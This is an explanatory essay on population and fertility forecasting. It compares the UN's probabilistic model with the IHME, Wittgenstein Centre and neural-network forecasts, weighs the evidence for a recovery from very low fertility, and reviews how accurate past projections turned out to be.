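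The figures for past fertility are uncertain too. Liu and Raftery (2018) report in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* that some 120 of the world's 200 or so countries have no long-standing, high-quality records of births. For Nigeria, they found a typical error of 0.40 children in direct estimates from the Demographic and Health Surveys and 1.36 in indirect estimates from another household survey programme. Their version of the model estimates the bias and spread of each type of source, treats the true past rates as unknown, and starts each simulated future from a different plausible past. The UN has allowed for uncertain past fertility in this way since 2022.

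In the 2024 revision, the UN drew 250,000 double-logistic curves and used them to simulate 2,000 future paths of the TFR for each country still in phase II. The paths differ in how fast the TFR declines, how low it falls and when they enter phase III, but all have done so by the end. The UN medium scenario uses the average of the 2,000 paths.

### The pull towards a long-run level

In phase III, the model pulls each country's fertility towards a level of its own:

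```
next year's TFR = μ + ρ × (f − μ) + random error
```

Here μ is the country's long-run level, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between f and μ that remains after a year. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. Under it, f tends to drift toward μ from above or below.

Suppose a country's TFR starts at 0.75 children per woman, its long-run level is 1.6, and ρ is 0.97. The gap is 0.85, and 3 per cent of the remaining gap closes each year, so the TFR rises by about 0.026 in the first year. After 23 years half the gap is left, and the TFR is about 1.2. After 50 years it is about 1.4, nearly twice its starting level but still well below replacement.

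Earlier methods would have given quite different results for the same country. Up to and including its 2010 revision, the UN assumed a long-run level of 1.85 children per woman everywhere. As Raftery and colleagues describe the rule, fertility in a country below that level rose by 0.05 every five years until it got there. Starting from 0.75, the TFR would reach 1.25 after 50 years. An early version of the statistical model used 2.1 as the long-run level for every country and closed 11 per cent of the remaining gap every five years. That gives 1.68 after 50 years, about a third higher than the UN's older rule gives from the same starting point.

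Since then the UN has estimated a separate long-run level for each country, using the same hierarchical approach as in phase II. In the 2024 revision the average across the 39 countries is 1.62 in 2100, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.33 to 1.85. The UN's old fixed assumption of 1.85 is now the top of that range. The UN still caps the worldwide average of the long-run levels at 2.1 and prevents any simulated path from falling below 0.5.

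The 39 countries are a selected group, because a country enters phase III only after its fertility has recovered. Their experience sets the long-run level for all the others once they enter phase III. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) therefore say in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* that recovery is built into the model. Whether very low fertility does recover is disputed.

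The population calculation also needs a birth rate for each age. The UN makes two projections of each country's age pattern and takes a weighted average of them. One continues the national trend, and the other moves towards a common pattern in which women have children at about 30 to 32 on average. In some low-fertility countries where the average age is already above 32, such as South Korea, Italy and Spain, the UN keeps the 2023 pattern.

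### Scenarios and prediction intervals

The UN publishes two kinds of range around its medium scenario, and readers often confuse them. The high and low scenarios set the TFR half a child above and below the medium in every country and every year, and nobody calculated how likely that is. The prediction intervals come from the simulated paths. For example, the 80 per cent interval for a country's TFR in 2076 covers the simulated values for that year, excluding the highest tenth and the lowest tenth.

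The UN's high and low scenarios assume that women have half a child more or half a child fewer than in its main projection. Alkema, Gerland and their co-authors found this range too narrow for countries where women have three or more children and too wide for countries where fertility is low. They put the 80 per cent interval for Burkina Faso's population in 2100 at 41 million to 126 million, much wider than the range between the two scenarios.

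The phase III equation shows why a range of half a child either way is too wide for low-fertility countries. In the early version, the random errors had a standard deviation of 0.10 children in each five-year period. The pull towards μ shrinks the effect of past errors, so they don't build up much. In the long run, the TFR varies around its level with a standard deviation of 0.10 ÷ √(1 − 0.89²), or about 0.22, and so stays within 0.28 of that level 80 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about the level itself widens the range, but probably still to less than half a child either way.

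For the world as a whole, the high and low scenarios give a far wider range than the intervals, because the scenarios move every country in the same direction. If countries' errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and much of the error cancels. For example, if 100 countries have equal numbers of women and each country's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.2 children, the standard deviation of the world average is 0.02 if the errors are independent and 0.2 if all the countries always move together.

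Forecast errors in different countries are partly correlated. In *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2012) estimated that when both countries have fewer than five children per woman, the correlation is 0.11 for two countries with no link and 0.46 for neighbours in the same UN region. If every pair of the 100 countries had a correlation of 0.11, the standard deviation of the world average would be 0.07, which is more than three times the figure for independent errors but about a third of the figure for perfectly correlated errors.

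The UN now includes these correlations when it calculates intervals for regions and the world. They matter most in regions with many countries of similar size. They triple the long-run variance of the regional TFR in Eastern Africa but raise it by only 10 per cent in Northern America, because 90 per cent of Northern America's women live in the United States.

### How the intervals did in tests

In an out-of-sample test, researchers fit a model on data up to some past date and compare its projections with what came later. Liu and Raftery fitted the model on data up to 2005 and checked its projections for 201 countries over 2005–2015, with and without allowing for errors in past data. Fosdick and Raftery fitted it on data up to 1990 and checked its projections for the UN's 22 regions over 1990–2010, with and without correlations between countries. The table gives the share of outcomes that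 fell inside the intervals.

| Test | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, past data treated as exact | 74.0% | 86.7% |
| Countries, errors in past data included | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Regions, countries independent | 68% | 89% |
| Regions, countries correlated | 75% | 94% |

Both changes bring the intervals' coverage closer to the stated probabilities. The regional result looks a little better than it should, because Fosdick and Raftery estimated the correlations from data up to 2010, which included the years they were testing.

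Ciganda and colleagues have since tested bayesTFR independently. They fitted it on data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006, and each time compared 15 years of projections with the outcomes in 144 countries and territories. Overall, the projection intervals contained the outcomes about as often as stated, and the median country's average error was 0.17 children per woman.

The overall figure combines errors in opposite directions. The projections were too low by 0.09 children on average where fertility started at or above 2.1, and too high by 0.08 where it started below 1.5, rising to 0.12 in the last five years. The intervals did worst for countries that started between 1.5 and 2.1. In the last five years, the 80 per cent intervals contained only about 63 per cent of the outcomes for these countries. Over all 15 years, almost 20 per cent of outcomes fell below the interval, when 10 per cent should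 have.

For a comparison of great powers, the model's errors at low fertility matter more than its good overall coverage. The United States, China, Russia, Japan and the large European states all have low fertility, and on this evidence the model tends to project too many births for such countries.

The longest of these tests covers 20 years, not 50. The 144 countries also provide much less evidence than 144 independent tests would, because their fertility tends to change in similar ways.

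### What the intervals leave out

A prediction interval shows how far the 2,000 paths spread if the model is right. Every path follows the same three phases, the last of which pulls fertility towards a long-run level. If fertility in some countries stays below one child per woman permanently, or keeps falling slowly, many of the paths will be wrong in the same way, and drawing more of them wouldn't help. To allow for this kind of error, forecasters have to compare the model with others built on different assumptions.

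The UN's projections only partly account for shocks common to all countries. The correlation of 0.11 between unrelated countries comes from errors between 1950 and 2010. If something new lowers birth rates almost everywhere, such as a worldwide change in how young people form couples, the true correlation will be higher and the world interval will be too narrow. The low scenario, which shifts every country down together, may then be a better picture of the future than the lower end of the interval, even though the UN doesn't estimate its probability.

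The UN's estimate of the chance that world population will peak this century rose from around 30 to 80 per cent in a decade, which the UN attributes to rapid fertility declines in populous countries. This may be an example of errors in different countries adding up. A revision of that size does not prove that the earlier figure was badly calibrated, because up to three in eight of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30 per cent likely can later reach 80 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375). But several large countries fell short of their projections together, and the more often that happens, the less a reader should rely on such errors cancelling out.

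A smaller omission is that the simulations vary how many children women have but, for any given number, not the ages at which they have them. Liu and Raftery, who point this out, expect the ages to matter much less than the number of births, because women have most of their children within a fairly narrow range of ages.

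## Whether very low birth rates will recover: the rival models

In the UN's model, very low fertility recovers towards a long-run level estimated from countries where fertility has already risen. Forecasters who leave out this recovery get a much smaller world population. Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020), in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, projected 8.79 billion people in 2100, 2.1 billion below the UN's projection at the time. They attributed a third of the gap to a faster fall in African birth rates and the other two thirds, about 1.4 billion people, to lower fertility in countries below replacement level, especially China and India.

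### Schooling and contraception as drivers

Vollset and colleagues at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) forecast cohort fertility, measured at age 50, and derive the yearly rates from it, because cohort fertility is steadier. In countries below replacement level between 1965 and 2017, the TFR rose in 29.4 per cent of yearly observations and cohort fertility in only 13.9 per cent. Many rises in the TFR therefore come from the timing of births rather than from larger families.

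The 2020 model has two drivers:

```
cohort fertility = constant + b × (contraceptive need met)
                   + s(years of schooling) + residual
```

Contraceptive need met is the share of women needing contraception who use a modern method, and s is a smooth curve. Both drivers describe the women at age 25, and together they account for 80.5 per cent of the variation across countries and years. IHME projects the residual, the part the drivers leave unexplained, as a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. If women in some country average 0.4 fewer children than expected from their schooling and contraception, the central forecast keeps roughly that shortfall, whereas the UN's phase III equation would close part of it every year.

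*Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* (Bhattacharjee, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) revises the earlier model by adding deaths under age five and population density as drivers. It forecasts a world TFR of 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100, with yearly births falling from 129 million in 2021 to 72 million in 2100. South Korea's forecast stays at 0.82 children per woman throughout.

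The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna, which works with IIASA, also uses schooling but sets the level of fertility by expert judgement. *Updating the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) Global Population and Human Capital Projections* (KC, Dhakad and colleagues, 2024) divides the people of 200 countries by age, sex and six levels of education, and projects each group separately. Women with less schooling have more children. Once a country's TFR reaches 1.8, the model moves these differences towards fixed ratios, under which women who stopped after lower secondary school have 1.35 times as many children as women with post-secondary education.

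If half the women in a country belong to each of those two groups, they have an average of 1.175 children. If all their daughters go on to post-secondary education, the average falls by 15 per cent, to 1, although neither group has changed its behaviour. The scenarios with faster schooling use this effect. In the central scenario, the group rates have to average to a national rate that experts chose, mostly from a survey of demographers in 2010–2011. For China, the experts expect 1.2 children per woman in 2030 and 1.4 in 2050, up from 1.1 in 2022. After 2050, every country's rate moves gradually towards 1.75, which it reaches in 2200.

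The two institutes' populations for 2100 differ by country, in millions:

| Country | IHME, 2020 | Wittgenstein Centre, 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| China | 732 | 800 |
| India | 1,090 | 1,392 |
| Nigeria | 791 | 697 |
| Pakistan | 248 | 491 |
| United States | 336 | 406 |

China has about twice as many people as the United States in both columns. But IHME's 95 per cent interval for China alone runs from 456 million to 1.5 billion, so neither column is a reliable guide to the actual ratio.

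### Objections to the drivers

Demographers criticised IHME's 2020 study soon after the *Lancet* published it. *Is global fertility really plummeting?*, an article in The Conversation, was written by signatories of a planned letter to the journal. The letter said that the study's models, data and assumptions needed more scrutiny. Ciganda and colleagues list the later complaints: poor starting data, uncertainty about how the drivers will develop, and the treatment of countries where the fall to low fertility is over.

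The starting data matter. For 130 countries and territories in 2038, IHME's 2024 revision gives an average TFR 0.15 below the UN's. The two series already differed by 0.05 in 2024, so a third of the 2038 gap comes from IHME's baseline and its first three forecast years.

A more basic objection is that the drivers have little room left to change. By KC and colleagues' figures, 97 or 98 per cent of people aged 20 to 39 in Europe and Northern America have finished at least lower secondary school. Schooling can't rise much further there, except at universities, so it explains little of how fertility will change next. The data for the 2024 revision also end with women born in 1972. Women born in 1990, whose choices produce today's very low rates, have not finished having children, so the model has to infer their behaviour from their mothers' generation.

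Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that birth rates have recently fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among women with little money or schooling. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which more schooling lowers fertility, because the women with the least schooling should change least. Better access to contraception might explain the pattern, and *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on their paper, suggests that birth control is the cause, with a delay. But Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick say that none of the usual explanations fits. They expect more educated people to have more children than less educated people within each country, the reverse of the Wittgenstein Centre's ratios.

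IHME tested the 2024 model on 2007–2021, and it was more accurate in every age group than a forecast of no change. Such a forecast was easy to beat because fertility was falling in most of the world.

The Wittgenstein Centre's weak point is that its expert opinions are old. In 2023 the European Commission, the UN and IIASA surveyed demographers again. KC and colleagues report that these experts thought fertility would probably stay very low in low-fertility countries and would fall more slowly than projected in high-fertility countries. These corrections make China smaller and Nigeria larger, so they partly cancel in the world total, but both raise Nigeria's population relative to China's.

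### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and the year 2300

Most climate research takes its population figures from the Wittgenstein Centre, through the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). These are five storylines about how the world might develop, each with its own assumptions about fertility, deaths, migration and schooling. SSP2 uses the central assumptions. SSP1 combines fast progress in education with low fertility, and SSP3 describes a fragmented world in which schooling stalls and fertility stays high. KC and colleagues project 7.4 billion people in 2100 under SSP1 and 14.5 billion under SSP3.

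Pielke objects in *Birth dearth or baby boom* that all of climate research depends on one institution and a small group of researchers for these scenarios. In the 2013 version, the central path peaked at 9.4 billion in 2070. The 2023 version raised the peak to 10.13 billion and moved it to 2080, partly because the population in 2020 was 200 million larger than projected and partly because fertility in Africa fell more slowly than expected.

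In November 2026 Samir KC extended four of the five pathways to 2300, leaving out SSP4 because its lasting inequality conflicts with his assumption that countries converge. Under SSP2 the population shrinks by 2.4 per cent between its peak and 2100, then by 58 per cent over the next two centuries, to about 4.2 billion. According to IIASA, 23 countries, home to 28 per cent of the world's people in 2100, reach their peak after that year. Under SSP1 the population falls towards 1 billion. KC (2026) says in *Humanity after the peak* that these are not extinction scenarios, although Geruso and Spears (2023) worry that a small enough population would be more vulnerable to threats that a larger one could survive.

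Nearly all of this follows from the long-run fertility level. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov calculated that a worldwide TFR of about 1.5 would leave 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200, while about 2.5 would give 33 to 37 billion. KC assumes 1.75 and also runs the central path with 1.50 and 2.00.

### What happened after earlier recoveries

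Ciganda and colleagues tried to forecast fertility without assuming either recovery or decline. They trained a small neural network, NeuralTFR, on examples from 230 countries and territories. Each example pairs twelve consecutive years of one country's fertility with up to fifteen years of what came next. They gave the network no country names, no data on schooling and no assumed long-run fertility level.

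They tested it in the same way as the UN's model, with fifteen-year forecasts from 1995, 2000 and 2006. Its typical error was 8.4 per cent, against 9.0 per cent for the UN's model and 12.6 per cent for simply extending each country's trend. The gap between the two models is small enough to be chance. It was larger among countries that started below 1.5 children per woman, where the error was about a fifth lower than the UN model's.

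A much simpler regression, which uses only current fertility and the last three yearly changes, did as well as the network. Both forecast nearly the same pattern, in which fertility over fifteen years rises a little from the lowest levels and falls from higher ones. The switch from rising to falling comes at about 1.5 children per woman in the historical record and at 1.66 in the UN's model. For a country between those two levels, the UN's model forecasts stable or slightly rising fertility, whereas fertility fell in the historical record. The United States was in that range in 2021, at 1.64 by IHME's estimate.

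Ciganda and colleagues also tracked the 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 by 2006, including China, Japan, Russia and most of Europe. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, which looked like good evidence for the UN's view. Many of these recoveries were near their highest point in 2015. But 32 of the 40 are now back below 1.5, and more than half of the 55 are at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

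For 2038, NeuralTFR therefore has very low fertility spreading without getting much deeper. This is how many of 130 countries and territories fall below each level:

| | Below 1.5 | Below 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, 2023 | 44 | 19 |
| NeuralTFR, 2038 | 58 | 12 |
| UN, 2038 | 42 | 11 |
| IHME, 2038 | 57 | 24 |

The second column is the weaker part of the forecast. The network's evidence that the lowest rates rise comes mainly from European countries after 1995 and 2000, and most of those increases have since reversed. Starting from 2006, the network, like the UN's model, forecast increases in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, but rates fell in all four. Ciganda and colleagues think the recovery they project is more likely to be too high than too low.

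Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick are more pessimistic. Their model has a single factor that all countries share, though it affects some more strongly than others, and that factor peaked in 1978. They conclude that separate national trends are pushing fertility down today, with 219 of them negative and none levelling off.

This describes the past well but is weak evidence about the future. When almost every national trend points the same way, the trends may have a common cause that a single shared series doesn't capture. A steady downward trend must also end at some point, since fertility can't fall below zero, but the model doesn't show where, so the two economists rely on judgement. They expect fertility to stay near 1 child per woman in East Asia, settle around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps hold near 1.5 in northern Europe, with only very religious societies keeping 1.8. Aris reports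 that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

### Postponed births

The best argument for recovery is that some of today's low fertility is a tempo effect, a temporary dip in the TFR while women postpone births. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a correction in 1998. It takes first births, second births and so on separately:

adjusted TFR = sum of TFR(i) ÷ (1 − r(i))

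Here TFR(i) is the part of the TFR that comes from i-th births, and r(i) is how many years the average age at that birth rises per calendar year. Suppose a country has a TFR of 1.2, made up like this:

| Births | Part of TFR | Yearly rise in mother's age | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.444 |
| Third and later | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
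| Total | 1.20 | | 1.42 |

If women stop postponing births, the total fertility rate should rise from 1.2 to about 1.4 even if no one wants a larger family. Fertility fell below 1.3 in much of southern, central and eastern Europe in the 1990s and rose in most of those countries in the next decade. Ciganda and colleagues attribute much of the rise to slower postponement.

The formula also implies that changes in timing can bring only a limited recovery. For postponement to reduce a true level of 1.6 to a TFR of 0.8, the average age at birth would have to rise by half a year every year. South Korean mothers were 33.8 years old on average in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). If that average rose by half a year annually, it would be nearly 39 by 2035. With a more ordinary annual rise of a tenth of a year, a TFR of 0.8 would correspond to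 a true level of 0.89. The formula describes only the present year, so it can't show whether women who have postponed births will have them before they are too old.

### South Korea's rise

Births are now rising in South Korea, long the standard example of fertility that never recovers. Its total fertility rate rose from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2025 and reached 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3 per cent higher than a year earlier. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) forecasts a rate of about 0.9 for the whole year, the highest since 2019.

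South Korea's statistics ministry gives three reasons for the rise in births: more marriages, more people in their thirties, and more favourable attitudes to having children. Only the second would raise births without raising the TFR, and it seems to be the least important. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that births rose 12.2 per cent that month and the TFR rose from 0.85 to 0.95. The TFR therefore also rose by about 12 per cent, so nearly all of the month's increase in births came from higher birth rates.

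The number of marriages is a useful guide to future births in South Korea, where few children are born to unmarried parents. Marriages fell by 11.7 per cent in September, the second fall in a row. The ministry attributes this to a holiday and to couples delaying marriage until payments to newlyweds begin next year. If that is right, marriages should jump in early 2027.

The rise already counts against IHME's flat forecast of 0.82, whose 95 per cent interval for 2050 has an upper limit of 0.92. It is much weaker evidence for the UN's long-run levels. At 0.9 children per woman, each generation is still less than half the size of the one before, and in September deaths outnumbered births by 4,705. Rates elsewhere in the region also offer little support for a recovery. KC and colleagues put China at 1.1 in 2022, and *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Thompson's interview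 with Fernandez-Villaverde, puts Thailand at 0.8.

### The low-fertility trap

Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa argued in 2006 that very low fertility may sustain itself through three feedbacks. Fewer births today mean fewer potential mothers in thirty years. Young people who grow up among small families come to want small families. And ageing societies tax the young more heavily, so young adults' incomes fall short of the standard of living they grew up with, and they put off having children.

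The first feedback reduces the number of births but not the TFR, which measures births per woman. So the hypothesis depends on the other two, and mostly on whether the number of children people want changes. Gietel-Basten and colleagues point to sizeable populations in which the ideal family has about one child and the TFR is as low as 0.6 to 0.8. There, ending postponement or paying for childcare would help couples have the one child they want but would do little to raise fertility beyond that.

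Germany, Slovenia and Romania are evidence against at least a strict trap, since fertility in all three rose substantially from very low levels. The 32 failed recoveries fit a trap, but they would also fit a world in which fertility fluctuates around a low average with no mechanism keeping it low. To tell these apart, researchers would need to track how many children young adults say they want. If that number stays near two while births fall, the obstacles are practical and a recovery is possible, but if it falls with births, the case for a trap is much stronger. South Korea's ministry reports that attitudes to having children have improved, which is the opposite of what a trap predicts.

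### Families that stay large

Some people expect fertility to recover because groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population. None of the models above divides people by religion or family background, so none could show this. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick say a changing population mix is one thing that could overturn their forecast.

Suppose 5 per cent of women belong to a religious community and have five children each, while all other women average 1.4. Replacement level is 2.1. The table starts with 100 women and shows what happens if all the community's daughters stay, and what happens if 40 per cent of them leave and average 1.4 children.

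| Generations later | Women, all stay | TFR | Women, 40% leave | TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.58 | 100 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 75 | 1.97 | 75 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 71 | 2.85 | 62 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 96 | 3.94 | 59 | 2.29 |

A generation is about thirty years, so within a fifty-year forecast the population still shrinks in both cases. Further ahead, the community keeps growing only if the number of children per woman times the share who stay is above 2.1. That means keeping more than 42 per cent of its daughters if women have five children each, or more than 70 per cent if they have three.

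The usual reply is that groups with large families don't keep having them. Iran has been a religious state since 1979, yet KC and colleagues calculate that it had 1.67 children per woman in 2019. Israel is the best counterexample, with 2.90 children per woman in 2021. Its rate stayed near three for fifteen years after 2006, while models projected a fall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues still forecast a decline, to 2.38 in 2050. Israel shows that a country can resist the trend for decades, but communities with five or six children per woman are small nearly everywhere, and they would have to sustain that rate for several more generations to bring about a recovery.

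The argument also works without a separate community, though more slowly. If children from large families tend to have larger families themselves, through genes or upbringing, fertility should drift upwards, because large families supply more of the next generation. Suppose women have 1.5 children on average, with a variance of 1.5. The average child then grows up in a family of 2.5 children (the mean plus the variance divided by the mean), one more than the average woman has. If each extra sibling raises a person's own family size by 0.15, fertility rises by 0.15 per generation, or 0.005 a year. That is smaller than the fall of about 0.015 a year that NeuralTFR projects for the world average until 2038. The same upward drift was present throughout the past century, when fertility fell by more than half, so it can produce a recovery only once the other causes of decline have weakened.

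### Peak and decline by source

The table uses IHME's 2020 study because NeuralTFR's forecasts end in 2038 and IHME's 2024 revision forecasts only fertility and births. The table's figures are central projections, in billions of people.

| Source | Peak year | Peak population | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 revision | 2084 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| KC and colleagues, SSP2 | 2080 | 10.13 | 9.88 |
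| Vollset and colleagues | 2064 | 9.73 | 8.79 |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, according to Aris | about 2056 | about 9 | — |

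## How past population projections compare with what happened

The UN's population projection for the mid-2070s differs from the most pessimistic rival projections by more than a billion people, and nobody can check them for decades. The target dates of many older projections have passed, though, and their errors follow patterns relevant to this disagreement.

### Before the United Nations

In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with a fixed ceiling, to the American censuses since 1790. With population in millions, it is

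```
population = 197.3 / (1 + 67.3 × exp(−0.0313 × years since 1780))
```

Growth on this curve is fastest when the population reaches half the ceiling, around 1914, and then slows at the same pace as it had sped up. The curve did well for thirty years. It gave 149 million Americans for 1950, and the census counted 151 million. But it gave 168 million for 1970, when there were 203 million, and 185 million for 2000, when there were 281 million. Pearl and Reed's equation used only the total population, not births, deaths or migration, so it could not allow for larger families or more immigration.

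By the 1930s birth rates in much of Europe were below replacement level, and demographers began to calculate how far populations would shrink. Enid Charles did this for England and Wales in 1935. In one of her calculations, birth and death rates kept falling as they had in recent years, and the population dropped from about 40 million to 4.4 million by 2035. The actual population is now more than 60 million. Charles's arithmetic was sound, since she carried the population forward by age, much as the UN does today, but the assumption that fertility would keep falling was wrong.

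Hardly any forecasters expected the baby boom. In England and Wales the total fertility rate rose from about 1.7 children per woman in 1933 to 2.9 in 1964, and in the United States it rose from a little over 2 in the mid-1930s to 3.7 in 1957. People who expect today's very low birth rates to recover can fairly cite the boom, but it started from about twice South Korea's present level, and by the mid-1970s fertility in both countries was below replacement again.

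In the late 1960s, people feared overpopulation. The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. Ehrlich's expectations for population growth were close to the official ones. He was wrong mainly about food, because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests faster than the population grew. The UN did not predict mass famine, but it too expected more deaths than there were. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared ten UN forecasts with outcomes up to 1990 and found that all ten overestimated the world's death rate.

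### Small errors for the world

The fullest review is the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), by a panel of the American national academies. In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for 2000. By the time of the review, the UN's estimate for 2000 was 6.06 billion, so the forecast was 3.6 per cent too high over 42 years. Of the UN's later forecasts for 2000, only the one made in 1968 missed by more than 4 per cent, with an error of 7 per cent. The panel puts the average error of forecasts made since 1958 at 2.8 per cent. Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, gives 2.6 per cent for eleven forecasts made since 1957.

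These errors are small relative to the total population, but the 1958 forecast looks less accurate when measured by growth. The UN expected about 3.4 billion more people by 2000, and the actual increase was about 3.2 billion, an error of 7 per cent.

The population estimates used to judge the forecasts also change. Between 1951 and 1996 the UN changed its estimate of the 1950 world population 17 times, 13 of them upwards. China's 1953 census alone added about 100 million people to the estimate. The UN has since raised its figure for 2000 to roughly 6.15 billion, which cuts the error of the 1958 forecast to about 2 per cent. These revisions may be partly why Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that no world projection since 1968 was off by more than 5 per cent.

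All the forecasts for 2000 that the panel examined were too high. The panel attributes this mainly to fertility falling faster in several countries in the 1990s than earlier trends suggested.

The 1958 forecast also owed much of its accuracy to luck. By Keilman's figures, it overestimated births by an average of 5.5 a year per thousand people between 1950 and 1990, and deaths by 7. Either error alone would have made the forecast badly wrong, but they mostly cancelled out, leaving projected yearly growth too low by only 1.5 per thousand.

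### Larger errors for single countries

Errors in country projections partly cancel when the countries are added up. Bulatao reports that, in projections 5 to 15 years ahead, the average error for a country was seven or eight times the error for the world. The National Research Council compared later estimates with nine sets of projections that the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994. The table gives the average error in per cent, ignoring its sign, for these projections and for two naive rules.

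| Years ahead | Published projections | Population stays the same | Last five years' growth rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 17.4 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 12.2 | 30.6 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 17.2 | 41.0 | 22.6 |

The naive rules seem more accurate at short horizons because the panel gave them the correct starting population, whereas the demographers had to estimate theirs and were off by an average of 3.3 per cent before projecting anything. After the panel adjusted for this, the published projections had about a third of the error of the no-change rule over 20 years, and two thirds of the error of the growth-rate rule. The demographers therefore added information, but much less than the comparison with the no-change rule suggests.

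Some projections were much further off than the average. Over 30 years, one in ten was more than 30 per cent too high and one in ten was more than 20 per cent too low. Errors were largest for the Middle East and North Africa, where 25-year projections were off by almost 25 per cent on average. Forecasters missed sudden flows of workers to the oil states and projected too many births in the region. In Iran, the total fertility rate fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about two by 2000.

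Projections were much more accurate for large countries. Over 20 years, the average error was 19 per cent for countries with fewer than a million people and 4 per cent for those with 100 million or more. All the candidates for great-power status are large, so the 4 per cent figure is more useful for comparing them. But if a forecaster puts one rival 4 per cent too high and the other 4 per cent too low, the ratio between them is off by about 8 per cent.

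### Too many children and too few old people

Keilman examined forecasts with base years from 1965 to 1985 by age group. For Europe and Northern America, they had too many children because birth rates fell sharply and unexpectedly from the mid-1960s. They had too few old people because death rates, especially women's, fell faster than the UN had assumed. According to the National Research Council, after 15 years the projected number of children under five in the two regions was 12 per cent too high and the projected number of people over 80 was 12 per cent too low. Such errors can offset each other and make the total look accurate, but a government using these forecasts to plan schools and pensions would have been wrong about both.

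Projections for the ages in between, roughly 15 to 64, were accurate, with errors within 2 per cent in either direction for the major world regions. These are the people who work and serve in armies, so this accuracy helps in forecasting state power, but only over short horizons. In a 50-year projection, most of the workforce will be people who haven't been born yet.

China and the Soviet Union broke the pattern. In forecasts for China, the number of children under ten was between 6 and 15 per cent too low after ten years, and the number of people over 80 was up to 10 per cent too high. Forecasts for the Soviet Union projected too many people over 65. The UN had assumed steady gains in life expectancy there, but it stagnated between 1970 and 1985, and for men it fell.

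Some of the errors by age were already present in the starting data. In the UN's first projections for Central America, the group aged 35 to 39 in 1950 was 5 per cent too large. The same error appeared in the group aged 40 to 44 in 1955 and moved up one age group every five years. Keilman subtracted each group's starting error from its later errors, which left only the effect of wrong assumptions. For Africa this removed nearly all of the error pattern, and for Asia it more than halved the errors for people over 40. In Europe and Northern America, where the starting data were good, it changed little.

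### Where the errors come from

Bulatao splits the error of a projection into four parts, one for the starting population and one for each component of change. If P is the true population after t years and P* is the projected one, then

```
ln(P*/P) =  [ln(P0*) − ln(P0)]      starting population
          + (b* − b) × t            births
          − (d* − d) × t            deaths
          + (m* − m) × t            net migration
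```

Here b, d and m are yearly rates per person, and the starred values are the projected ones. Suppose a forecaster starts with a population 3 per cent too large and projects 20 years ahead. The projected birth rate is 3 per thousand too high, the death rate is 2 per thousand too high, and net migration is 0.5 per thousand too low. The four parts are 0.030, 0.060, −0.040 and −0.010. They add up to 0.040, so the projected total is about 4 per cent too high. Their absolute values add up to 0.14, which corresponds to an error of about 15 per cent.

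For seven actual sets of projections, the same calculation gives an average error of 13 per cent when the component errors are added as absolute values, and 7 per cent when errors in different components can cancel. In 61 per cent of cases, the errors in births and deaths had opposite effects on the population total, so they partly cancelled. Bulatao suggests that economic development explains this, because birth and death rates both fall faster than projected when a country develops faster than forecasters expect.

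How much each part of a projection contributes to the error depends on how far ahead the projection runs. The National Research Council found that errors in the starting population explained at least 60 per cent of the bias in 5-year projections, about 20 per cent in 20-year ones and about 10 per cent in 30-year ones. Over 30 years, errors in births mattered three to four times as much as errors in deaths. Bulatao adds that demographers also often get current birth, death and migration rates wrong. Together with errors in the starting population, these errors account for more than half of all error in projections of up to 25 years.

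The population figure that a projection starts from can be badly wrong, as it was in Nigeria. The country's 1991 census counted 88 million people, but demographers had expected 123 million. Every projection made for Nigeria in the preceding years had therefore started far too high, whatever it assumed about birth rates.

In the panel's analysis, migration caused at least as much error as fertility. Forecasters correctly predicted the direction of net migration in only 60 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

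Errors in world population projections come largely from a few countries. In a typical forecast, about half of the total error comes from the three countries with the largest overestimates and the three with the largest underestimates. China, India, Nigeria and the United States have contributed most.

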